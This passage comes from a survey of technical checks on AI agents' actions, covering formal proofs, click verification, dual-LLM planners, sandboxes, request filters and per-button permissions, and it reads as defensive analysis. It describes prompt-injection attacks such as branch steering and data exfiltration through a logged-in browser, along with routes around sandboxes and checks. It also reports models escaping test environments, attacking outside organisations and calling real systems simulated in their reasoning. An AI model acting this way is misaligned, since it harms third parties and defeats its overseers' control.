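An agent that can't find a proof can't act, so the scheme's usefulness depends on how often agents find proofs and how much overhead the process adds. Ciliberto and colleagues report no figures for either. They recommend measuring search time, checking time and requests that expire, and comparing the total overhead with that of other safeguards on the same tasks. They would also count refused calls and violations alongside completed tasks, so that a system that refuses everything doesn't look successful.

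The proofs for the travel contract should be easy. In the sample session, which is only schematic, each is a single line of Lean. For a booking, the line has Lean evaluate the clauses for each possible reply. Lean's standard automation can do this sort of arithmetic without an AI prover. Harder contracts may need real proof search, especially if much of the state is hidden.

LACUNA's results suggest some caution, because one model rarely got its code past the compiler on telecom tasks, and passing a type check is usually easier than proving a theorem. But the model carrying out the task can leave the proof to a separate prover, and nobody has to trust that prover either.

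AI provers have improved quickly. Ciliberto and colleagues point to several language models that find formal proofs at scale, and to a 2026 project in which a language model developed a substantial proof that a compiler translates programs correctly. By late 2026, AI systems could write machine-checked proofs far harder than those needed for a hotel booking. The difficulty that Necula and Lee named in 1996 is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for contracts about payments, bookings and recipients. Speed and price may still matter for an agent that makes hundreds of calls an hour.

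Better provers can't prove a safe call's obligation when it is false because a tool's model is too broad, as with the owner's bank card. They also can't add a missing fee or fix a badly written clause. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the models and clauses, which people have to review.

A strong prover could also find a bug in the checker and use it to get a false statement accepted. One defence is to run several independently written checkers and require all of them to accept the proof. A false proof then succeeds only if it exploits a fault in every checker.

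### Cryptographic certificates

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes a different kind of proof, which is short and can keep the underlying data private. With such a proof, a bank could confirm that a payment matches an invoice without seeing the invoice.

The method turns a rule into arithmetic in which 0 means "true" and any positive number means "false". An equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a payment must equal the invoice amount and be at most 500 euros. With c equal to 0 if the payment is within the limit and 1 otherwise, the rule is

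(payment − invoice)² + c = 0

A 480-euro payment for a 480-euro invoice gives 0 + 0 = 0 and passes, while a 520-euro payment for the same invoice gives 1,600 + 1 = 1,601 and fails.

Checking an action takes four steps. The firm fixes the rule, and a compiler translates it into equations like this one. The agent, or a prover working for it, produces a cryptographic proof that it has data satisfying the equations. The bank checks the proof and rejects the payment if the proof fails. The certificate also identifies the rule, the proposed action and the proof system's settings, so an auditor can later see which version applied.

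Such a proof shows only that suitable data exist, so an agent could make up an invoice for 480 euros. The rule would also have to tie the data to a real invoice, for example by requiring the supplier's digital signature. Gabbay stresses that a certificate doesn't show that the rule was well chosen or that the compiler is free of bugs. The paper is a proposal and leaves a full implementation and measurements of how much computation the proofs require to future work.

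## Checking clicks and keystrokes

Rules, types and proofs work on the text of an action, and the text of a click is only a pair of coordinates. In the screen agent's version of the Northgate payment, the last action was click (610, 540). To apply the firm's 500-euro limit to that click, software has to find out which button is at that point and what pressing it would do. It also has to make sure that neither changes before the click arrives, and that the agent didn't choose the click because of deceptive text on the screen. Researchers have at least a partial answer to each of these problems.

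### From coordinates to named buttons

The accessibility tree can supply much of the missing meaning. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes software that prepares this information for agents, mainly on Macs. For each element, it gives a role (such as "button"), a name, a position, a state (such as "enabled") and the actions the element supports. A screenshot can show the word "Send", but not whether it belongs to a working button. If the button supports a native press action, the agent can have the operating system press it without using coordinates. A checker then receives something close to press("Send"), which it can compare with a rule.

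A checker can also start from the coordinates and look up the element. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test for phone agents. A click counts as adding an item to the cart only if the agent clicked inside an element labelled "add to cart". Xiaomi uses the test to score agents afterwards, but software could run it just as easily before the click.

The same information also helps agents complete tasks. On a set of Mac tasks, TACTILE raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about 10 percentage points in applications with good accessibility data and about 6 in the rest, where the agent often had to rely on text recognition or the screenshot. Liu and colleagues found that video timelines, chat histories and remote desktops often lack usable accessibility entries. Some entries are out of date or list actions that don't work reliably.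 A checker that refuses every unlabelled click would therefore rule out some applications almost entirely.

### Testing a tap against the request

A label identifies the "Confirm" button but doesn't contain the payee or the sum. VeriSafe Agent, a checker for phone agents, gets such facts from the app itself. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, describe how it works:

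1. A language model, GPT-4o, translates the user's instruction into logical rules about the app's state.
2. The agent proposes a tap. Code inside the app intercepts it and reports what the app's state would become.
3. Software compares the expected state with the rules.
4. If the tap is critical, the app runs the button's normal code only when every condition holds. Otherwise the agent receives a list of the conditions it hasn't met.

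Their example is an instruction to reserve restaurant R before 7 p.m. today, and to do nothing if no table is free. In simplified form, the rules are:

```
name = R, date = today, time < 19:00, table free      →  Reserve
Reserve, reservation succeeded                        →  Done
name = R, date = today, time < 19:00, no table free   →  Done
```

If the agent taps "Reserve" on the page of restaurant S, the first condition is false and the tap has no effect. A condition is also false if the app hasn't yet reported the value it checks, so the agent can't get past it by skipping a page. For the invoice, the rule would require the payee to be Northgate Paper and the amount to be 480 euros. The bank's app would report the contents of both fields when the agent taps "Confirm". The firm could add its own limit of 500 euros as a further condition.

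The researchers tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions for 18 popular apps. Half of the instructions matched a recorded sequence of actions. The researchers had altered the other half so that they no longer matched, for example by changing "top-selling books" to "newly released books". In its best configuration, VeriSafe Agent judged 98.3% of the cases correctly. It raised a false alarm on about four of the 150 matching cases and missed about one of the 150 mismatches. This configuration could use a stored list of relevant conditions for each instruction. Without that list, accuracy was 94.3%.

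An agent completed 10 of 25 difficult tasks alone and 23 when the checker gave it a list of unmet conditions. When a language model reviewed each action instead, the agent completed none of the 15 tasks it had failed alone. In the accuracy test on difficult instructions, a model that reviewed actions in advance wrongly objected to 60% of the correct cases.

These results depend on detailed knowledge of each app. The researchers didn't have the apps' source code, so they labelled the screens and their effects by hand. In ordinary use, developers would have to declare the states themselves, which would take an estimated five to ten lines of code per state. A bank willing to do this for its "Confirm" button might find it little more work to offer agents a payment tool call. The approach is more attractive for a firm that can add declarations to its own old software but not a full set of tool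 calls.

VeriSafe Agent also relies on the agent to mark its own critical actions. For any other action that breaks a condition, the checker only gives a warning, and allows the action if the agent repeats it. This works for honest mistakes, but an agent that pursues other goals could leave its critical actions unmarked. The bank's app could solve this by treating every tap on "Confirm" as critical.

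Payments would also need a stricter comparison of names. The checker treats two pieces of text as equal if a language model gives them similar enough numerical representations. That lets "Jan 01" match "January 1st", but it might also let one supplier match another with a similar name.

### When the screen changes before the click

A screen agent's click comes some time after the screenshot it is based on. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this delay on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds and a maximum of just over 13. During the delay, an advertisement can load and push a button down the page, so the click lands on something else. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

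Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it precisely. Write s_c for the state of the page when the agent looks at it and s_u for its state when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The click goes wrong when

Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

In a test of ten open-source agents on nine specially built pages and five real websites, every agent failed on some of them. The three agents that clicked elements by reference handled layout changes, while the seven that clicked at coordinates did not. No agent handled changing values. In one case, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost at most 600 dollars. The price was 500 dollars when the agent looked and 700 when it pressed the button. Accessibility data can't prevent this error, because the agent pressed the right button.

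The defence is to look again just before acting, as Wang and colleagues' system at Microsoft does. While the model is working, the browser in Jiang and colleagues' version records new and removed elements, altered text, and changes to size and to properties such as whether a button is disabled. Immediately before the click, software checks this record and, if it finds a relevant change, cancels the click and alerts the user.

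After the researchers added this defence, an agent that had failed all 14 cases failed none of them in ten runs of each. Warning the agent in its instructions to watch for changes had made no difference. The check adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step and leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click. That gap is much shorter than the several seconds the agent spends thinking, and an outsider would find it hard to predict when it will occur.

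Xu's defence works across the whole desktop. It takes a second screenshot and compares it with the first, checking the area around the click separately from the rest of the screen. It also checks the list of open windows for suspicious new ones. It stopped the click in all 180 trials with a visible change, raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, and took less than 0.1 seconds.

Comparing screenshots caught almost none of the invisible changes, because the two screenshots were the same. Xu recommends also checking the page's underlying structure, which would be closer to the browser record. Even both checks together might miss a change in what a button does if its appearance and place in the page stay the same.

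Both defences can also stop harmless clicks. Xu's defence cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the click area change noticeably. That limit suits a desktop where little is moving, but a video playing in another window would presumably exceed it constantly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that pages with rotating advertisements will cause unnecessary pauses. If each pause produces an alert, users may dismiss the alerts as readily as they approve routine commands.

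The call pay("Northgate Paper", 480) avoids most of this problem because it contains its own values, which nothing on the screen can alter. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could offer a similar protection for clicks. The agent would submit a click with a condition, such as "press Confirm only if the amount still reads 480.00", and the browser would test the condition and press the button in one uninterruptible step. Current browsers have no such function.

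### Writing the plan before reading the screen

The checks so far compare a click with what the agent or the user intended. Prompt injection can change the agent's intention. If it makes the agent decide to pay a fraudster, the clicks that make the payment will match what the agent intended. One defence is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern (LLM stands for large language model). A trusted planner decides which actions to take but never reads untrusted text directly. An isolated model reads that text but can only return values, such as a date or a sum. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that this separation protects the control flow, since an attacker's text never reaches the planner. The data flow is still exposed, because the attacker's text can affect the values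 the isolated model returns. If an invoice contains a false account number, the isolated model may return it, and the planned payment goes to the wrong account.

CaMeL and Fides, two systems for agents with typed tools, protect both. According to Foerster and colleagues, CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a complete program with explicit limits on access, and the interpreter that runs the program enforces those limits. Fides has its planner choose one action at a time and hides the results of earlier tool calls from it.

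Applying this to a screen seems impossible at first, since a screen agent normally chooses each click by looking at the result of the last one. Foerster and colleagues found that the possible results are often predictable. A web page may or may not show a cookie notice, and a browser may or may not already be open. That is how the planner in their system, CaMeL-NOVA (January 2026), can write its branching plans without a screenshot. For the invoice, part of the program might look like this:

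```
page = describe_screen()
if verify(page, "a cookie notice covers the page"):
    click(find("button that rejects cookies"))
    page = describe_screen()
if verify(page, "the payment form is open"):
    click(find("payee field"))
    type("Northgate Paper")
    click(find("amount field"))
    type(amount)
else:
    stop("payment form not found")
```

The isolated models carry out describe_screen, which returns a description; find, which returns a pair of coordinates; and verify, which returns true or false. The interpreter puts these values into the program.

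Much of the length of these plans comes from CaMeL-NOVA's instructions, which tell the planner to check the screen before each action. With basic instructions, the average plan is far shorter:

| | Typed tools | Screen, basic instructions | Screen, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

With typed tools, about four-fifths of the branches depend on values already in the program. On a screen, nearly every action needs a check of what has appeared and a fallback in case the expected item isn't there. About half of a CaMeL-NOVA plan is fallbacks that go unused in a given run, but they are still worth having. On a set of 60 tasks with three attempts each, the agent solved 11 with the basic instructions and 35 with CaMeL-NOVA's.

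### How well blind plans work

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications. Thirty of these have no automatic test and count as successes by default. CaMeL-NOVA solved 15.0% of the other 339 on the first attempt and 22.7% within three, using UI-TARS, a small open model, to read the screen.

The paper presents the protected agent's 29.0% success rate as an improvement over the 24.4% for UI-TARS alone. Both figures include the 30 automatic successes, and the protected agent's figure allows three attempts, while the one for UI-TARS appears to allow only one. With one attempt each and the automatic successes removed, the protected agent does slightly worse, at 15.0% compared with about 17.7%, even though a separate and much stronger model wrote its plans.

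Pass@k, a success rate over several attempts, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. An agent with a 30% chance on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of at least one success in five. An unprotected agent would also gain from extra attempts. Pass@k also assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt, which a benchmark's test script can do but the user often can't. In real work, a failed attempt can also do harm, so an agent that pays the wrong supplier on its first try and the right one on its second has not succeeded.

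The same caution applies to the result with Claude Sonnet 4.5. CaMeL-NOVA solved 28.4% of the 109 tasks assigned to Claude on the first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts. The claim that it keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance is based on the second figure. The 109 tasks seem to be the ones that unprotected Claude had solved, since adding the 30 automatic successes gives exactly Claude's overall score of 37.7%. This selection is somewhat unfair to CaMeL-NOVA, because unprotected Claude would probably fail some of the same tasks if it tried them again. Even so, 28.4% is the better guide to what a user would get from one attempt. Unprotected agents have also improved a great deal since these tests.

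CaMeL-NOVA used only 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A variant built on Fides used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the planner the whole history again at every step. On the 60-task set, the Fides variant solved 33.3% of tasks at the first attempt and 66.7% within five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for CaMeL-NOVA, so planning step by step brought no clear benefit.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

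Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks that make a fixed plan take a branch that suits the attacker. A wrong answer from the isolated model can also make the agent click in the wrong place. In the invoice program, the payee's name is safe because the planner wrote it. The amount comes from the invoice, so it could be wrong, but the program can compare it with 500 before typing it. The coordinates returned by `find` are harder to check, because a wrong pair looks much like a right one.

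In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem on a discussion website. The plan was to upvote a particular post. In four of five runs with deceptive content on the page, the agent downvoted a different post, even though the interpreter ran the planned steps in the planned order.

CaMeL's rules about where labelled values may go require operations with a fixed meaning, and a bare click doesn't have one. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the rules out of CaMeL-NOVA and suggested translating click coordinates into meaningful actions as future work.

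Tracking values is also not enough when a program branches on what it has read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes several of these designs in a form that a computer can check, and confirms that an injection can't add a call to a dual-LLM agent's plan. But a program might pay a fixed sum to a fixed supplier only if an email describes the invoice as urgent. Neither the sum nor the supplier came from the email, so neither carries a warning label, yet the email's author decides whether the payment happens. CaMeL has a strict mode that labels such decisions too, although the paper doesn't model it.

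Foerster and colleagues tried two redundancy checks against misleading content. One compared the isolated model's answer with the page's structure. In the other, independent models reviewed the answer against the screenshot and the instruction. The structural check blocked one kind of deceptive advertisement but missed another. The model review raised token use to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent. Deceptive content still got through, even when the researchers let the review raise so many false alarms that it interrupted too much legitimate work.

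Attackers can do less than they could against an ordinary agent, because they can only exploit actions that the plan already contains. Misdirecting a specific task, such as a bank transfer, may take several consistent wrong answers. The risk is greatest in routine steps that appear in many plans, such as closing a cookie notice.

### Showing the planner part of the screen

Two designs from October 2026 let the planner see some of the screen rather than none of it. They show the parts that the application's developer controls, such as menus and field labels, and cover the parts that outsiders can write, such as reviews and emails.

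Choudhary and colleagues' system, Secure-CUA, writes a small program for each action instead of one for the whole task. Suppose a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The system works as follows:

1. Software covers the review with a labelled placeholder.
2. The planner writes a program that requests the review's text and types it into the Description field.
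3. An isolated model reads the review. The planner never receives the text, only a reference to it.
4. A separate model finds the Description field on the covered screen.
5. Software checks that the chosen element accepts typing, then inserts the text.

If T is the trusted part of the screen and U the untrusted part, the action is

a = f(T, g(U))

Here g extracts the requested values and f builds the action from them. The planner fixes both functions before any model reads U, so the review can determine the text the agent types but not the field it types into. An instruction in the review to use the Title field becomes part of the copied text. The fourth step fixes the weakness that Choudhary and colleagues found in CaMeL-NOVA because the model that locates the field never receives the review or an advertisement.

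SA-CUA, the system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), covers the whole screen by default and uncovers only what a fixed rule marks as trusted. It also blocks clicks and typing in untrusted areas. A value from an untrusted area can be used for an important action only if it matches a trusted source. For example, an email address from a message must match the user's contact book. The firm's list of saved payees would serve the same purpose. The software works out what to expect without looking at the new value, so an attacker can make the match fail but can't get a value of their choice accepted.

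Both teams compared their systems with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-NOVA:

| Test | Unprotected | CaMeL-NOVA | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues: 400 web tasks, average of three models | 55.1% | 13.2% | 53.6% |
| Seip and colleagues: 65 tasks with injections, Qwen3.8-27B | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Seip and colleagues: 99 ordinary web tasks, same model | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |
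| Seip and colleagues: 36 OSWorld tasks, same model | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |

These comparisons may understate CaMeL-NOVA's performance, because teams with competing systems ran it. Choudhary and colleagues also kept the older GPT-5 as its planner, and its performance depends largely on the planner's quality. But two separate teams found wide gaps, so seeing the menus and labels evidently helps a planner a great deal.

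Secure-CUA did better than the unprotected agent on all four websites with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but scored as much as 13.4 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5. It used about 10% more tokens than the unprotected agent and took about three times as long. The 400 tasks contained no attacks, so the case for its security rests on a proof. The proof assumes that software covers everything an attacker can write, using rules the researchers wrote by hand.

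Seip and colleagues automated that work. A language model proposes the rules from an accessibility tree in which software has replaced every piece of text with its length, so the page's wording can't influence the proposal. A second step can remove rules but not add them. The researchers tested the rules on 160 screens from 18 websites and 13 desktop applications. The rules exposed none of the roughly 6,500 elements in which an outsider could write freely. An earlier method, which shows everything except what a model marks as untrusted, left 37% to 44% of such elements visible on web pages. However, SA-CUA also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on the model. It hides more when the accessibility data is incomplete, because areas with no entry stay covered.

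No attack succeeded against SA-CUA in any of the three test collections. In the 65 tasks with injections, 46.2% of the attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent in at least one of three runs. Stronger models may resist attacks without such a design. Claude Opus 5 with its standard safeguards resisted all ten attacks that Seip and colleagues considered hard, while two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Ten attacks are too few to establish that Opus 5 is safe, but a firm that uses Opus 5 would have to weigh the uncertain security gain from SA-CUA against the tasks SA-CUA can't complete. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many with caching, which reuses repeated parts of the model's input.

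Some of the lost tasks depend on facts that no trusted source can confirm. If a user asks for a laptop that meets some condition, often only the seller's description can show whether it does. SA-CUA can report the description but can't rely on it to make the purchase. An agent with a typed buy operation would have the same problem, because the facts would still come from the seller.

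## Sandboxes and the need to close every other route

A sandbox limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Unlike a check, it doesn't evaluate individual actions or whether the user wants them. For example, the firm's agent might work in a sandbox that lets it read only the invoices folder and connect only to the firm's mail server and bank. Separate software would check each payment against saved payees and spending limits.

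| Action | Sandbox alone | Payment check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Northgate Paper 480 euros | Allows it | Allows it |
| Pay a fraudster's account 480 euros | Allows it, because the agent may use the bank's site | Refuses it |
| Run a script that sends the payroll folder to an unknown server | Blocks both the folder and the server | Doesn't examine it |

Both payments use the same website and files, so a sandbox that permits the correct payment also permits the wrong one. The sandbox helps when an action falls outside the check, or when a check is wrong. If someone has approved the script believing that it converts invoices, the sandbox still blocks its access to the payroll folder. If the payment check has a bug, limits on files and websites don't help, but the firm can cap its loss by giving the agent access only to an account that holds 1,000 euros.

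According to Anthropic's sandboxing documentation, Claude Code checks a command's text against permission rules before the command runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running program. The sandbox's limits therefore still hold when a command does more than its text suggests, for example by downloading and running a script.

### Files, processes and whole machines

Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system features Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The limits also cover every script and program the command starts, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, so moving a forbidden step into a second script doesn't get around them.

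Users have to turn this sandbox on. Codex's sandbox is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It limits writing to the current workspace and keeps commands off the network unless the user allows access.

A rule about which folders the agent can write to can leave an indirect way out of the sandbox. Some files contain commands that the computer runs automatically, for example whenever the user opens a terminal. If the agent can write to such a file, the commands it adds may later run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

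An ordinary sandbox shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the user's other programs, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape the sandbox. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, including the kernel. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates virtual machines as the strongest form of separation for this reason. The firm could give its agent a virtual machine that holds only copies of the month's invoices. No command could then read the payroll files, because they wouldn't be on the machine.

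### Network allowlists

A network allowlist lists the sites a program may contact. In Codex, a rule for `*.example.com` covers pay.example.com but not example.com itself, and deny rules override allow rules. OpenAI's network policy for its own use of Codex allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

An allowlist controls where data goes but not what the data contains. Claude Code's filter doesn't normally decrypt traffic and relies on the site name the program supplies, so a program can sometimes disguise its real destination. Anthropic also warns that allowing a site as broad as github.com can let data leak. An agent could post a file to a stranger's project there without contacting any forbidden site.

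### Filtering what the browser sends

A filter inside the browser can set finer limits than a list of sites. When a user clicks "Confirm" on a shopping or banking site, the browser sends the site's server a message called an HTTP request. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, describe a browser extension that applies rules to these requests. It works in four steps:

1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which gives each important kind of request a name. On Amazon, for instance, a request to the checkout address is called PlaceOrder.
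2. The developers or another trusted party write policies for the named actions, such as "allow PlaceOrder if the total is at most a set amount".
3. A language model selects policies that fit the user's request and fills in values, such as 50 dollars. It reads only the request and the policies, so text on a web page can't influence it. The user confirms the selection.
4. The extension intercepts each request from the agent's browser session and allows or blocks it.

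The rules apply no matter how the agent reached the button. When Meng and colleagues tried blocking an agent from opening a site directly, the agent found the site through a search engine and clicked the link. A filter on requests covers both direct visits and clicked links.

The 50-dollar limit has the same weakness as the firm's limit on single payments, because an agent could check out two carts of 49 dollars each. CeLLMate can count requests, so a policy can allow only one purchase. Amazon's order request also doesn't contain the total, so the extension has to read it from the page, where it may be out of date if the agent has just changed a quantity. CeLLMate slows the agent down to give the page time to update.

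CeLLMate blocks the attacks in WASP, a collection of prompt injections against web agents, and increases running time by 7.25% to 15%. The language model selected the right policies more than 94% of the time, so some requests would run under the wrong policies unless the user noticed.

CeLLMate's main obstacle is that each website needs a sitemap. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 operations on GitLab, a site for software projects. If a sitemap leaves out an action, CeLLMate adds no protection for that action. The filter also doesn't track where values came from, so a rule that limits only the amount wouldn't stop a payment to an account number from a forged invoice.

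### Working on a copy, and actions that nobody can undo

An agent can also work on a copy of the firm's files, so that a person or software can check the changes before applying them to the originals. OpenAI recommends this for code. Codex can produce a patch, which is a file listing the proposed changes, and frequent saved versions let the user undo changes a few steps at a time. Codex makes the folder that holds those versions read-only by default. Backups need the same protection, because an agent that can delete both a file and its backup can permanently destroy the data.

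Restoring files doesn't reverse an agent's effects elsewhere. If the firm restores yesterday's payment records after an agent corrupts them, today's payments have still left the bank. The restored records don't show those payments, so the daily total restarts at zero and the agent could pay the same invoices again. The firm would have to update the records from the bank's statement before the agent resumed work.

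*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives deleting data, transferring money and unlocking physical devices as examples of irreversible actions. Publishing can also be irreversible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model under test that put a harmful software package on a public site. The site removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. A firm can therefore let an agent edit copies freely, but it needs to check payments, emails and publications before they happen.

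### Other routes around the check

The guarantees of type checking and formal proof hold only if every action is checked, a condition called complete mediation. Suppose the firm allows only verified programs to call its payment function, but also gives the agent an ordinary shell. If the shell can read a file containing the bank's access key, the agent can bypass the verification by contacting the bank directly. It could also do so through a browser that is logged in to the bank.

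Coding agents have many such routes. The table shows which ones Claude Code's shell sandbox covers once the user has turned it on.

| Route | Does the shell sandbox cover it? |
|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Yes, apart from the exceptions below |
| Built-in tools for reading and editing files | No, separate permission rules apply |
| Built-in tools for fetching web pages and searching | No, separate permission rules apply |
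| Local add-on programs that supply extra tools | No, they run with the user's full access |
| Commands that the user has exempted | No |

A sandbox setting that stops commands from reading a file doesn't stop Claude Code's built-in reading tool from opening it. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also retry it outside. Usually a person or another model has to approve the retry, but no new approval is needed if a rule already allows the command. Administrators can turn off both ways of running commands outside the sandbox.

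Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient for agents that run unattended. It advises users who turn off approval prompts to run all of Claude Code inside a virtual machine or another isolated environment, which also contains the file tools and add-ons.

Blocking routes one at a time works only if the firm knows them all, so keeping credentials away from the agent is more robust. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment has. Before the agent starts, Codex's cloud version removes the passwords and keys needed to set up the project. Anthropic's cloud service keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and gives the agent a more limited credential. The firm could likewise store the bank's key only in the software that checks payments. A shell command could still reach the bank's server,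 but it couldn't make a payment without the key.

### What a screen agent inherits

This arrangement is harder to set up for a screen agent, because it usually works in the user's own browser session. If the user is logged in to the bank, the agent can do anything the bank's website lets the user do, such as adding payees or raising the transfer limit. An agent that acts through tool calls can use only the operations somebody has connected, so it can have `pay` without `add_payee`.

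Meng and colleagues describe an attack on Operator, an earlier web-browsing agent from OpenAI. A user asked it to look into a problem on a public software page, where an attacker had planted instructions. The agent went to a different site, copied the user's private email address and sent it to the attacker. It needed no password because the user had already logged in.

The contrast depends on how people set the agents up. A shell can give an agent as much access as a logged-in browser, and a business could give its screen agent a separate bank login that can prepare payments but not send them. That works only if the bank offers such a login, whereas the business can leave an operation out of its own list of tools without anyone's help.

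### Access rules for individual buttons

Gong and colleagues' system, CSAgent, brings function-by-function permissions to screen agents. It also covers tool calls and shell commands. Each rule depends on the operation and on the user's purpose, because the same operation can be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. For deleting a file, the rules might be:

| User's purpose | Conditions for deleting |
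|---|---|
| Clear out temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
| Remove a particular file | The user's request names the file, and the system doesn't need it |
| Tidy up many files | The files are duplicates or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

A language model drafts these rules while developers are building the application, and the developers can review them. Other systems have a model write rules during each task, but the rules vary between runs. When Gong and colleagues had a model write rules for the same function several times, their similarity averaged only 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with the model's randomness set to zero.

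For a screen agent, CSAgent has to connect each click with the operation it triggers. During development, a language model searches the application's source code for the function behind each button, and other software traces what that function does. At the start of a task, a second language model identifies the user's purpose from the request. When the agent proposes a click, CSAgent finds the element at those coordinates, looks up its function and tests the conditions for that purpose. If a condition fails, CSAgent can ask the user or give the agent guidance.

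Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks. For shell commands and Android apps, they paired users' requests with actions that didn't fit and counted how many of those CSAgent allowed. For AgentDojo, they used live agents and prompt injections.

| Test | Harmful actions or attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| AgentBench, shell commands | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld, screen actions | 1.21% |
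| AgentDojo, tool calls | 1.97%, compared with 47.18% without a defence |

The paper's headline figure is that CSAgent stops 99.36% of attacks. That figure is based on the geometric mean of the three attack success rates (the cube root of their product), which the very low rate for shell commands pulls down sharply. The ordinary average of the three rates is 1.1%, which would mean that CSAgent stops 98.9%.

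The choice of average matters more for speed. The paper reports that CSAgent adds 6.83% delay, but it added 48.46% on AgentDojo, so the ordinary average over three benchmarks must be at least 16%. The paper also reports a 9.33% fall in completed tasks. Under attack, agents on AgentDojo completed 35.48% of their tasks with CSAgent and 53.75% without it. Part of this loss occurred because the researchers ended a task at the first refusal, when a real user could have stepped in.

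Gong and colleagues also prove that CSAgent never runs an unsafe operation. The proof assumes that the rules capture every safety condition, an assumption they accept is unrealistic. It also assumes complete mediation, which means that the agent's own software must get a decision from CSAgent before each action. If that software also offers a shell that skips this step, CSAgent's rules have no effect on the shell. CSAgent also needs an app's source code, and a firm can't usually get the code of its bank's app.

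### Test environments with an open connection

Several AI companies found in 2026 that their sandboxes hadn't contained their models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to run on practice machines with no internet connection, and the models were told they had none. But a configuration mistake had left the connection open in the test environments, which an outside company had built.

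The earliest incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover the open connection until July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. None of the affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusions. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a similar mistake in tests that the same outside company, Irregular, ran for Meta.

In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It also found that a monitor reading the model's reasoning after a run would have missed one of them, because the model had described the real systems as simulated. A closed network connection would have stopped the model regardless of its reasoning.

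The incidents are useful evidence about sandboxes, because the same configuration mistake could expose any agent's environment. They also show why an instruction can't replace a technical limit. They are poor evidence of how often an invoice agent would misbehave, because these models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the usual safeguards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to:

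- confirm that the sandbox is closed before every test;
- allow no connection except to the model itself, and keep the access keys outside;
- have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision;
- monitor each run and end it if the model goes beyond the agreed targets.

Ordinary users can run a simpler version of the first test. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code suggests asking the agent to write a file outside the permitted folders and confirming that the attempt fails. The agent has to run the command itself, because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox.

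A correctly configured sandbox can still let an agent out. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a closed test environment, and had then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the settings wouldn't have revealed that flaw. A second sandbox around the first could have helped, unless it had the same flaw.

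Some agents also need internet access to do their work. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access in tests, and Ortutay reports that the models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Before tests that need a connection, Anthropic now plans to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

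## What each kind of agent can reach and how well it performs

Checks are worth having only if the agents that pass them can still do the work. That depends on an agent's reach, which is how much software it can operate, and on how often it succeeds with that software. Screen agents have wider reach, but most test scores cover only tasks the agent could attempt, so they reflect little of this advantage.

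### How much software has tools

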